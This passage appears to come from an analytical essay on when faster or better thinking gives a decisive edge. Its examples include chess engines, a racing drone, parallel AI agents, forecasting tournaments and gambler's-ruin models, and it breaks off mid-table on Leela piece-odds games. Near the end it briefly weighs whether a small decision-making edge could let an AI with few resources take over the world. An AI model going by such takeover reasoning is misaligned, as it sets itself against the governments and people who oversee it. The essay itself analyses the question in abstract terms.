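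The preparation also took a lot of computation. Evaluating the positions took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, or about 24 years. Even if training took no computation and the network answered instantly, this would save engine time overall only after about 530 million moves, one for each position evaluated. In fact the network is too slow for computer tournaments. Ruoss and colleagues report that a newer design outperforms their networks at a similar size while using less computation. Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, show the newer design finding a long march by the king that the grandmaster Nigel Short once played.

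### Racing drones

A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 14 metres in half a second, so a racing pilot cannot deliberate about each turn. In 2022 an autonomous drone called Swift became the first to beat champion-level human pilots in head-to-head races. Its developers had trained part of the system with data from cameras that tracked the drone's exact position.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that needed no outside tracking at any stage. In Abu Dhabi in April 2025, it beat the other AI teams in a time trial and then three human world champions in a knockout contest. One network finds the gates in images from a single camera. Another, with only three layers of 64 neurons, sets motor commands 500 times a second. This second network learned in a simulator how to fly the course fast, so it does not plan a route in flight.

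The drone won its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the knockout races was 19.14 seconds. The official results list no finishing time for any of its three human opponents, or for the drone itself in the final. The recorded times are therefore better evidence of its speed than its three wins.

Bahnam and colleagues prepared the network for surprises by varying the properties of the simulated drone, many of them by 40 or 50 per cent. On the real drone's fastest lap, the forces on it sometimes went beyond the 30 per cent range they used for testing, but the drone still finished. They also had to choose in advance how much risk the drone would take. Their most reliable network completed 88 per cent of 43 flights but was several seconds slower than the ones they raced. The network that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights.

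Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes a 2026 autonomous drone race in the United States in which every team has the same drone, with one camera and no GPS, so the teams compete only on software.

### When the situation is new

The drone in Abu Dhabi did badly when it met something its developers had not prepared it for. It could not detect other drones, and in a separate race between four autonomous drones, it took the lead, came up behind the slower drones and crashed into one. It also relied on the gates being rectangular to work out its position. That was no problem in Abu Dhabi, where, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), all the gates were identical. Human pilots can fly through gates of a new shape without any training.

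Sharp turns caused another failure by pushing the drone's motion sensor past its limit. The network that won the time trial crashed the drone twice, both times because of the resulting false readings. The team found the cause and had the software estimate the acceleration from a model of the drone whenever the sensor failed. All three flights with this correction succeeded. The team could work out this correction between flights, which the network could not have done in flight.

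Ruoss and colleagues' chess network had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all seemed certain to win, it had no basis for choosing between them, and it carried no plan over from one move to the next. It sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To address this, the team had the program consult Stockfish whenever the network's five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 per cent. A little search was enough in this case because the program could detect when the network's choice of move was unreliable.

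These cases do not measure how quickly a learned response worsens as situations become less familiar. The chess puzzles come closer, because they are unusually hard and only about 1 per cent of their starting positions were in Ruoss and colleagues' training data. Search reduced AlphaZero's failures on them from 18 to 4.4 per cent and Leela's from 4.1 to 0.4 per cent. But puzzles from ordinary games are still a familiar kind of chess, so search may restore less, or more, of the lost performance on other kinds of problem.

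A rival can also seek out unfamiliar situations. Ruoss and colleagues warn that opponents who played their network many times might find its weaknesses, since it nearly always plays the same move in the same position.

### Which work can be divided

Many copies can help with a new problem that nobody has prepared for. If a share f of the work has to be done in order and the rest divides evenly among n copies, they finish faster than a single copy by a factor of

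1 / (f + (1 − f)/n).

Under Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, the share of the work that has to be done in order limits how much faster many copies can finish it. If that share is 5 per cent, the work can't be done more than 20 times as fast, however many copies are used. 100 copies finish about 17 times as fast as one, and 10,000 copies about 20 times as fast.

The work of evaluating chess positions can be split almost perfectly among processors, because no evaluation depends on another. A thousand processors could have done Ruoss and colleagues' 8,864 days of work in nine days. Training the network is harder to split. Processors could share the 4,096 examples within each step, but the 10 million steps had to run in order, because each began with the network that the previous one had produced.

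Searching for a chess move is hard to divide efficiently among copies of a program. Suppose every position has 30 legal moves and the program looks four half-moves ahead. In the best case, alpha-beta search has to examine 1,799 final positions, because what it learns about one move lets it skip most of the replies to the others. If 30 copies each take one of the first moves and share nothing, each has to examine at least 929. Together they do about 15 times as much work as a single copy and finish less than twice as fast. Copies that share results during the search can do better.

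The search for a new idea may divide well among copies if they try different things. Suppose one copy would need 10,000 hours on average to find the key idea for solving a problem, with the same chance of success in every hour, and then 20 hours to work out the details. A hundred independent copies would finish in about 120 hours on average, and 10,000 copies in about 21. But copies that follow the same line of thought only repeat each other's work, and adding copies doesn't help if none of them could ever find the idea.

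In Jones's simple model of a contest between such searches, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. This is roughly what happened in Hex, though Jones notes that the similarity could be a coincidence. In this model, 10,000 copies would beat 100 copies 99 per cent of the time. The larger group's answer might still be only slightly better, since the gain from choosing among more ideas often falls off quickly.

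The copies also have to combine their results. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so they cannot all follow each other's work. When they write parts of a program separately, those parts have to work together. In January 2026 the coding company Cursor had a swarm of agents build a web browser in a week without human help. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the browser "kind of works" (Fortune, 2026).

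### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used many copies to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's agents proved that it does not, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can speed up without limit in a finite time.

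According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and succeeded 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, a single agent at the same pace would have needed about 100 years to do as much thinking, and 100 agents about a year. The time saved was probably less than this, because some agents must have duplicated each other's work or followed approaches that a single agent would have abandoned after an earlier failure. OpenAI does not report how long a smaller group would have taken.

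The agents seem to have worked separately most of the time. They wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. OpenAI also used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received some of these ideas.

Some steps had to happen in order. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. If work on the two problems began at about the same time, more than half of the 88 hours had passed by then. After the agents found the proof, writing and checking a version that a computer could verify took another 17 hours.

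The two problems also show how many copies can do much more work without taking proportionally longer. The easier problem took at most about 5,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000, or 176 times as many, but less than twice as much elapsed time.

This much thinking is expensive. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the tokens for the whole effort, which included other problems, would have cost $15 million, and those for the Navier–Stokes part $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

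The 88 hours also do not include much of the preparation. The agents used an unreleased model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra and could read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. OpenAI began only after hearing rumours that others had solved such a problem. The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had worked on related problems for most of a year with the help of AI, including OpenAI's models. Buckmaster has raised the possibility that OpenAI's model benefited from their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

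Many other things contributed to the speed, so the case cannot show how much of it came from the number of agents. It does show that a group with enough money can do decades' worth of thinking in a few days, at least on a problem where agents can try many approaches separately and a computer can check the answer.

### What still needs slow thought

Some decisions remain slow even for an agent with good preparation and many copies, because the important facts emerge only at the moment of choice, no stored response fits them, and each step of thinking depends on the one before. For example, a negotiator who receives an unexpected offer may have to work out what it reveals about the other side, then what the other side would accept, and then what to propose. Copies could examine several replies at once, but each would still have to go through the steps in order. If the offer would expire before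 they finished, only faster thinking or a method with fewer steps would help.

Sometimes only a small part of a decision has to be slow. On Flight 1549, a program could have planned the landing almost at once, leaving the captain to decide only whether the risk was acceptable. An airline could have considered even that question in advance, though not every detail of the case.

Preparation also makes the remaining slow thinking more effective. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess tournament, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero used the same number of search steps per move, but Leela had the better network and finished 388 Elo points ahead.

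## What limits the value of thought apart from the time it takes?

An agent that could think instantly would still have to wait for cells to grow and ships to arrive. It also could not foresee events that depend on details too small to measure. Beyond some level, greater intelligence may barely change an agent's choices. People often cite these limits alongside the time deliberation takes, but they would remain even if deliberation were instant.

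### Waiting for the world

Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster thinking just as it limits the gain from more copies. Suppose a project spends a share w of its time waiting for experiments, shipping or other people, and the rest thinking. If thinking became instant, the project would go 1/w times as fast. A project that spends 80 per cent of its time waiting would go only 1.25 times as fast, and one that spends 20 per cent waiting would go five times as fast.

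| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is ten times as fast | Speed-up if thinking is instant | Speed-up if thinking is instant and waiting falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 8 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 | 20 |

A tenfold increase in thinking speed raises the share of a project's time spent waiting from 20 per cent to 71 per cent, because the thinking takes less time and the waiting does not. Most further improvement must then come from waiting less, as in the last column.

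The law assumes that the agent cannot think while it waits. If it can, thinking faster matters even less. A team with eight months of experiments and two months of analysis might do all the analysis during the experiments, in which case instant thinking would save no time. A deeper thinker could still have an advantage, because each slow experiment leaves it plenty of time to design the next one well.

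Mathematicians hardly have to wait for the outside world. OpenAI's agents could prove their Navier–Stokes result in 88 hours partly because a proof needs no experiments.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed these limits in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much output rises when a firm adds one more worker or machine and changes nothing else, and Amodei asks the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a very intelligent AI may also run short of something else. The essay lists five factors that can hold intelligence back:

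- *The speed of the outside world:* cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- *The need for data:* particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity:* nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- *Constraints from people:* laws, habits and fears can hold back a technology that works, as they have with nuclear power.
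- *Physical laws:* nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, and predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, a project can run ten times faster only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the project's original length. If waiting originally took up 80 per cent of that length, the agent would have to cut the waiting to an eighth of its original duration, however fast it thought.

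Better thinking can reduce the time spent on experiments, either by reducing their number or by running them at once. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 components is faulty and each test takes a day. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 days on average. If a single test can cover a whole group, the agent can test half the components, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, finding the fault in ten days. A cleverer plan takes one day. The agent gives each component a different ten-digit binary number and runs ten tests at once, one for each digit. Each test covers the components with a 1 in that place, so the ten results together give the number of the faulty component.

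No agent could guarantee success with fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations. The plan also fails if each component needs its own test. How much waiting an agent can avoid therefore depends on how wasteful existing experiments are, which varies by field.

Amodei points out that clinical trials take so long partly because many drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. By a common rule of thumb, a drug with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 400 patients per group, and one with an effect four times as large needs about 25. An agent that designed better drugs could therefore test them in smaller trials. But if a side effect takes five years to appear, even a small trial has to last five years to detect it.

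### How far ahead anyone can see

In some systems, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast starts at e and doubles every T days, it reaches e · 2^(t/T) after t days. If the forecast is useful only while the error stays below L, it is useful for

T · log₂(L/e) days.

Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten doubling times of the error, because 2^10 is 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds the same amount again. Whether this is a small gain depends partly on how fast errors grow. If they double every day, the forecast gains ten days, but if they double every two years, it gains 20 years. It also depends on how far ahead people can already forecast. Someone who could forecast two doubling times ahead can now forecast twelve, which is six times as far.

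Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence as arguing that uncertainty fundamentally limits intelligence, because beyond some horizon it dominates and more computing power does not help. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that people may be far from them.

Some people are further from these limits than others. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. They also did better than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified information.

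Better methods can also extend how far ahead events can be predicted. Sotala notes that weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork before modern meteorology. People may likewise understand less of a political or economic system than a machine could. According to research Sotala cites, people's mental simulations rarely include more than about three causes. One professor used three (inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less expert forecasters considered only two and relied mostly on ideology.

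Over longer periods, skill seems to help much less. An earlier study by Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting is impossible. They argued that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could have known how.

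### Do returns fall with the length of a plan?

Barak and Edelman base their case against a superhuman strategist on this kind of unpredictability. Forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach, and making the best possible forecast takes more skill and data. Beyond some point, however, the future is so unpredictable that a simple rule of thumb does as well as any sophisticated method. Leaders of companies and countries have to plan that far ahead, so superior information processing should help them less than it helps engineers, whose work others can judge as soon as it is finished.

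The formula for error growth gives a similar pattern. Suppose one forecaster starts with an error a tenth as large as the useful limit, and another starts with an error a thousand times smaller than the first forecaster's. Their forecasts remain useful for about 3.3 and 13.3 doubling times, respectively. The better forecaster's advantage is greatest between those two points, because both forecasts are good enough before the first and neither is after the second.

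The argument therefore depends on how far ahead real strategic decisions require forecasts. Even a thousandfold advantage in precision is worthless if a ten-year business plan requires a forecast 20 doubling times ahead, but if the plan requires one only five ahead, only the more precise forecaster can make it. Barak and Edelman offer no measurement that would settle this, and they present their figure of predictability as a cartoon.

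They also argue that long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 35 per cent of ten-step attempts reach their goal, but only 0.5 per cent of fifty-step attempts do. A system that learns only from final success would rarely get useful feedback on long plans. This is a reason to expect AI to learn long-term planning slowly, but it does not limit how much an agent would gain from planning well once it had learned.

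One reader of the essay objected that scientists and engineers make long plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before it was clear the approach would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Another reader pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long strategy that gives it a large advantage.

### The test scores of chief executives and doctors

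Barak and Edelman support their argument with Swedish data collected by Dal Bó and colleagues. The scores come from tests Swedish men took for military service, and the table shows each group's average in standard deviations above the mean.

| Occupation | Average test score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
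| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |

The heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had lower test scores. Barak and Edelman reason that if the ability to process information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of the population on such tests, about three standard deviations above the mean.

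The same table contains some evidence against them. Among chief executives, average test scores rise with company size, and earnings nearly triple. Larger companies presumably require more complicated long-term decisions, so intelligence seems to matter at least as much there. This is only a correlation, and family background or education could raise both test scores and the chance of running a large firm.

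Pay is also a poor measure of what intelligence contributes to a job, because it depends on how scarce a skill is, on bargaining and on how much money each decision affects. A slightly better decision that raises profit by 0.1 per cent is worth 10 million kronor to a company that earns 10 billion. High pay for chief executives could therefore mean that small differences in judgement are very valuable, whatever produces them.

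The selection of leaders is no better a measure, because companies choose leaders for many traits at once. Suppose a company picks the most suitable person in every thousand, and intelligence has a correlation of 0.25 with suitability. The people chosen average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability but only about 0.84 in intelligence, which is close to the figure for large Swedish companies. Yet in this model, each extra standard deviation of intelligence makes a person 0.25 standard deviations more suitable, with no diminishing returns. The Swedish data are therefore evidence that other traits matter a great deal, but not that the benefit of intelligence levels off.

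Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would do better with more intelligent leaders, because companies that pay their leaders so much have a strong incentive to choose well. But they also say that people often disagree about whether a chief executive was any good, even with hindsight. If boards cannot tell who succeeded, competition does little to help them learn which traits lead to success.

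Finally, all these people fall within the narrow range of human ability, so we cannot infer from their scores what an agent far outside that range would gain.

### Acting without a forecast

An agent can often control what it cannot predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and responds.

Repeated correction works even when errors grow exponentially. Suppose a machine's error in position doubles every minute, and an agent can measure and correct it to within a millimetre. Left uncorrected, a one-millimetre error passes a metre in ten minutes. If the agent corrects it every minute, the error never exceeds about two millimetres, however long the machine runs. But if the agent takes ten minutes to work out each correction, the error reaches a metre every time. The unpredictability doesn't depend on how long deliberation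 takes, but coping with it may require very fast thinking.

Political shocks can work the same way. Sotala cites Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner, who argue that superforecasters might not have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001 but could probably have predicted much of what followed, such as whether the United States would threaten military action. An agent that revises its plan quickly after each surprise does not need to forecast them all.

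An agent can also choose actions that help in most possible futures. A company can keep cash in reserve when it does not know which product will succeed, and a city can build stronger houses when it cannot predict earthquakes. Kahneman and Klein say that skill is possible in poker and warfare, despite high uncertainty, because good moves reliably raise the chance of success. The better poker player wins over enough hands, even though no player knows the next card.

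Correction requires some influence over the outcome and a decision that the agent can revise. An agent that can measure a hurricane precisely may still be unable to move it, and a company that has built a factory in the wrong country cannot gradually move it to the right one. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest for large, irreversible decisions whose results arrive years later, and much weaker for strategies that an agent can adjust as it goes, which include much of what chief executives do.

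### Is there a ceiling on intelligence?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, proposed a more general limit in March 2026. He conjectured that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", where the ratio is roughly how efficiently a system turns information into skill. Making a system more intelligent would then be like making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Chollet thinks that individual people have not quite reached the bound, but that the most intelligent are close enough to have little room for improvement.

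In some problems, the available data limit how much better thinking can help. If a coin is roughly fair, an estimate of its chance of heads from ten tosses has a standard error of about 0.16. Halving that error takes 40 tosses, and greater intelligence can't extract the extra information from the first ten. If a learner that wasted half the information in each toss began to use all of it, it could at most halve the number of tosses it needed.

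It is much harder to say how close people are to the bound in more complicated tasks. They are nowhere near it in chess, where the best engines play far better than the best people. Even a small remaining improvement can be valuable if many steps must all succeed. A planner with a 10 per cent chance of failing at each step almost never completes a fifty-step plan, but one with a 1 per cent chance completes it 61 per cent of the time. The difference would be smaller if both could check their work and try again.

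Chollet also expects machines to have other advantages, such as greater processing speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he argues that people can get most of these from external tools. Using a tool takes time, so his argument is more plausible for a scientist with a year than for a pilot with ten seconds. Even if machines and people were equally good at converting information into skill, time pressure could give the machines a large lead.

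Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion from computer science. Once a computer is complex enough to be general-purpose, it can in principle run any program that another such computer can, so its performance depends on its resources rather than the sophistication of its parts. They suggest that people crossed such a threshold with language, and that human achievement has since depended more on shared knowledge than on individual brains. On this view, Newton could go further than Archimedes because he was born later. But two general-purpose computers are equivalent only if both have enough memory and time. One might take a second to solve a problem that takes the other a century, so the argument does not limit how valuable speed can be.

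### Forecasting as a test

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI will change the world gradually, think there are few real tasks in which AI can far surpass people as it has in chess. In many others, they expect chance to cause a high "irreducible error", and they think people are already close to that minimum. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

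Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls forecasting a great test case for whether AI will surpass the best people. If AI reaches their level and stops there, something may be special about the human level. If it keeps improving, it could also surpass people at other skills.

AI has now roughly reached that level. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked higher than superforecasters on questions about data such as share prices and economic statistics.

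The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. A one-point lead means roughly that the leading team gave 1 per cent more probability to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the best ten bots by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer lead could easily be due to chance. The top four individuals were all professionals, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten.

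Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15 per cent.

None of these results shows that AI is meaningfully better, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands. But the results are weak evidence for the ceiling on which it is based, because irreducible error also makes real differences in skill hard to detect. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and has an average squared error of 0.21. One who says 80 per cent averages 0.22. A tournament would need about 340 such questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, and the Metaculus Cup has about 50.

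The same problem affects older evidence for a ceiling. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study in which the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on films. Those percentages are reductions in root mean squared error, a measure that makes useful advantages look small. A forecaster who gives each team a 50 per cent chance in every game has an error of 0.5. One who correctly identifies a 62 per cent favourite in every game has an error of 0.485, only 3 per cent lower. But someone betting on those favourites at even odds would gain an average of 24 pence per pound staked.

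Superforecasters' accuracy in this comparison is also uncertain. ForecastBench last collected their predictions in 2024 and estimates how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are therefore being compared with superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the objection because it sells superforecasters' work, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

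ForecastBench also shows its participants the current market price on some questions, so a system can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, reliably beat the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The price may already have reflected almost everything anyone could know, which would put it near the ceiling on forecasting accuracy, or the test may be too noisy to reveal a better forecaster.

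The trend since 2025 looks more like a rapid rise than a ceiling, but the latest improvement, from 1.25 points behind to 0.26, is too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander expected a fairly clear answer within a year and a decisive one within two.

These tournaments also leave out the forecasts an agent most needs when choosing what to do, which are about what would happen if it took one action rather than another. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and experts still think they trail the best superforecasters. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI's agents solved one in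 September.

AI forecasts can be more useful than equally accurate human forecasts because they arrive much sooner. Alexander asked one system whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and estimated a 7 per cent chance, which took five minutes and cost $8. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

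de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, considers speed the main advantage of AI forecasters, and thinks that their judgement is generally worse than people's. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, writes that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

Other factors, such as competition, eventually limit the gains from faster thinking. A startup founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and other people's AIs were competing for the rest.

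## When does a better decision-maker win decisively?

Competition often leaves even a very good decision-maker with only a small edge, but that edge can settle a contest if it applies to enough decisions. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was "right 50.75 percent of the time" and that this was enough to make billions. If its bets were independent and equal in size, the firm would have a 56 per cent chance of being ahead after 101 bets and a 93 per cent chance after 10,000. After 100,000, it would almost certainly be ahead.

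### How small edges add up

In an example from Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the 2016 chess engine Komodo has an expected score of 0.94 per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, based on their ratings. Branwen treats this as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game. Komodo would then win a best-of-five match about 99.8 per cent of the time, so Carlsen's chance falls from 6 per cent in a single game to about 0.2 per cent in a match.

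Counting draws makes the match even more one-sided. If the score of 0.94 came from 88 per cent wins and 12 per cent draws, Komodo could not lose the match. It would fail to win only if it drew all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

The smaller a side's edge in each round, the more rounds it needs to win reliably. A side with a 55 per cent chance in each round wins a five-round match 59 per cent of the time and a 101-round match 84 per cent of the time. To win 99 per cent of matches, it needs about 540 rounds. A side with a 51 per cent chance needs about 13,500, because an edge one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many rounds to give the same chance of winning the match.

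Skill can also compound within a single project. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as it needs and who takes twice as long on each step, so the project takes four times as long. If mistakes also meant doing everything twice, it would take eight times as long.

### Starting with fewer resources

A side that makes better decisions may start with much less money or equipment than its rival. The standard model of such a contest is the gambler's ruin. Two sides hold N units between them, and the loser of each round gives one unit to the winner. The contest ends when one side has all N units.

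Suppose the better side wins each round with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. Let W(i) be its chance of ending up with everything when it has i units. After the next round it has either i + 1 or i − 1 units, so

W(i) = pW(i + 1) + qW(i − 1).

It follows that each extra unit adds q/p times as much to the side's chance as the unit before it. Adding up these gains gives, whenever p is not exactly one half,

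W(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N).

With even odds, a side's chance is just its share of the units. A small edge changes this a great deal:

| Chance of winning each round | Wins everything from 20 units of 40 | Wins everything from 5 units of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 51% | 69% | 18% |
| 55% | 98% | 63% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 87% |

A side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round is more likely than not to take everything, even if it starts with only 5 of the 100 units. It is most at risk early on, when a short run of bad luck can ruin it. If it reaches 20 units, its chance of winning rises to 98 per cent. The contest lasts about 580 rounds on average, compared with about 190 when each side starts with 20 units.

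### When the edge does not add up

These results assume many small rounds. If each side has 20 units and stakes them all at once, the better side wins only 55 per cent of the time. With stakes of 5 units per round, it wins 69 per cent. A side that makes worse decisions should therefore try to settle the contest in a few large rounds.

The rounds also have to be independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival has found a flaw in the better side's method and can use it to win every round. The better side's chance of winning overall then cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many rounds it plays.

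An edge may also disappear as rivals learn. If the weaker side copies the stronger one's method after 20 rounds and the odds become even, the stronger side wins a 101-round match only 58 per cent of the time, instead of the 84 per cent it would win if it kept its edge. An edge may instead grow because the leader can invest its winnings. Suppose two sides are equally skilled, but whichever is ahead wins each round with probability 0.55. A side that leads by 25 units to 15 then takes everything 82 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent if every round were even.

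Rivals may also form an alliance against the leader. In this model, pooling their units makes almost no difference. A leader with 20 units and a 55 per cent chance of winning each round beats either a single rival with 20 units or an alliance with 100 units about 98 per cent of the time. An alliance matters much more if its members also pool their knowledge. If that reduces the leader's chance in each round from 55 to 49 per cent, the leader's chance of defeating the 100-unit alliance falls to about 1 per cent.

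The model also gives the richer side no advantage within a round, which is often unrealistic. For example, a large company can outspend a small one on every product. If the side with 95 units uses them to reduce its rival's chance in each round from 55 to 45 per cent, the rival's chance of winning everything falls from 63 per cent to about three in a billion.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* makes a similar objection to arguments that compare AI with chess engines. Chess players start with equal resources, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI that wanted to take over the world would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

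### Chess with missing pieces

Chess can also test what happens when resources are unequal. Versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero play people after giving up one or more pieces. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that the time limit essentially affects only the human, because Leela moves quickly however long the game is. The games therefore show how much extra thinking time helps the weaker player.

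In November 2025, 19 players at a chess club in Jerusalem played the chess engine Leela in slow games of 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela played 31 of the games without one of its rooks. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. A player rated 2321 would be expected to score the same against them in ordinary games.

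Leela also played without one of its rooks against grandmasters from the world's top 50, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. It won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. In a 60-move game, the human gets about two hours in the slow format and five minutes in the fast one. The humans seem to have gained nearly 600 rating points from having 24 times as long.

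The true effect is probably somewhat smaller. Leela often allows early draws, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline, so its rating depends on its opponents. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, it performed at 2417, about 490 points below its level in the fast games. Many of those players were also young and probably better than their ratings suggested.

The Leela project estimates that, in slow chess, a human needs a rating of about 2600 for an even match if Leela gives up a knight and about 2400 if it gives up a rook. That difference is about 200 points, so even at 490 points, going from five minutes to two hours helped the humans more than Leela giving up a rook instead of a knight would have.

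Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a test with a much larger handicap: Leela started without its queen, and the human without only a knight. The project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games. Larry Kaufman, who helps run the project, then allowed an extra second per move.

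Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize, by 20 points to 14. Leela's rating was over 100 points lower when players had an extra second per move. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second added about 40 per cent to the human's time. Some of the players' improvement probably came from practice, because most of the slower games were played after they had tried the faster format.

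The results vary with both the handicap and the time limit. The results for Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players, come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. "Bullet" games are even faster than blitz and usually allow each player about a minute.

| What Leela gave up | Speed | Human opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
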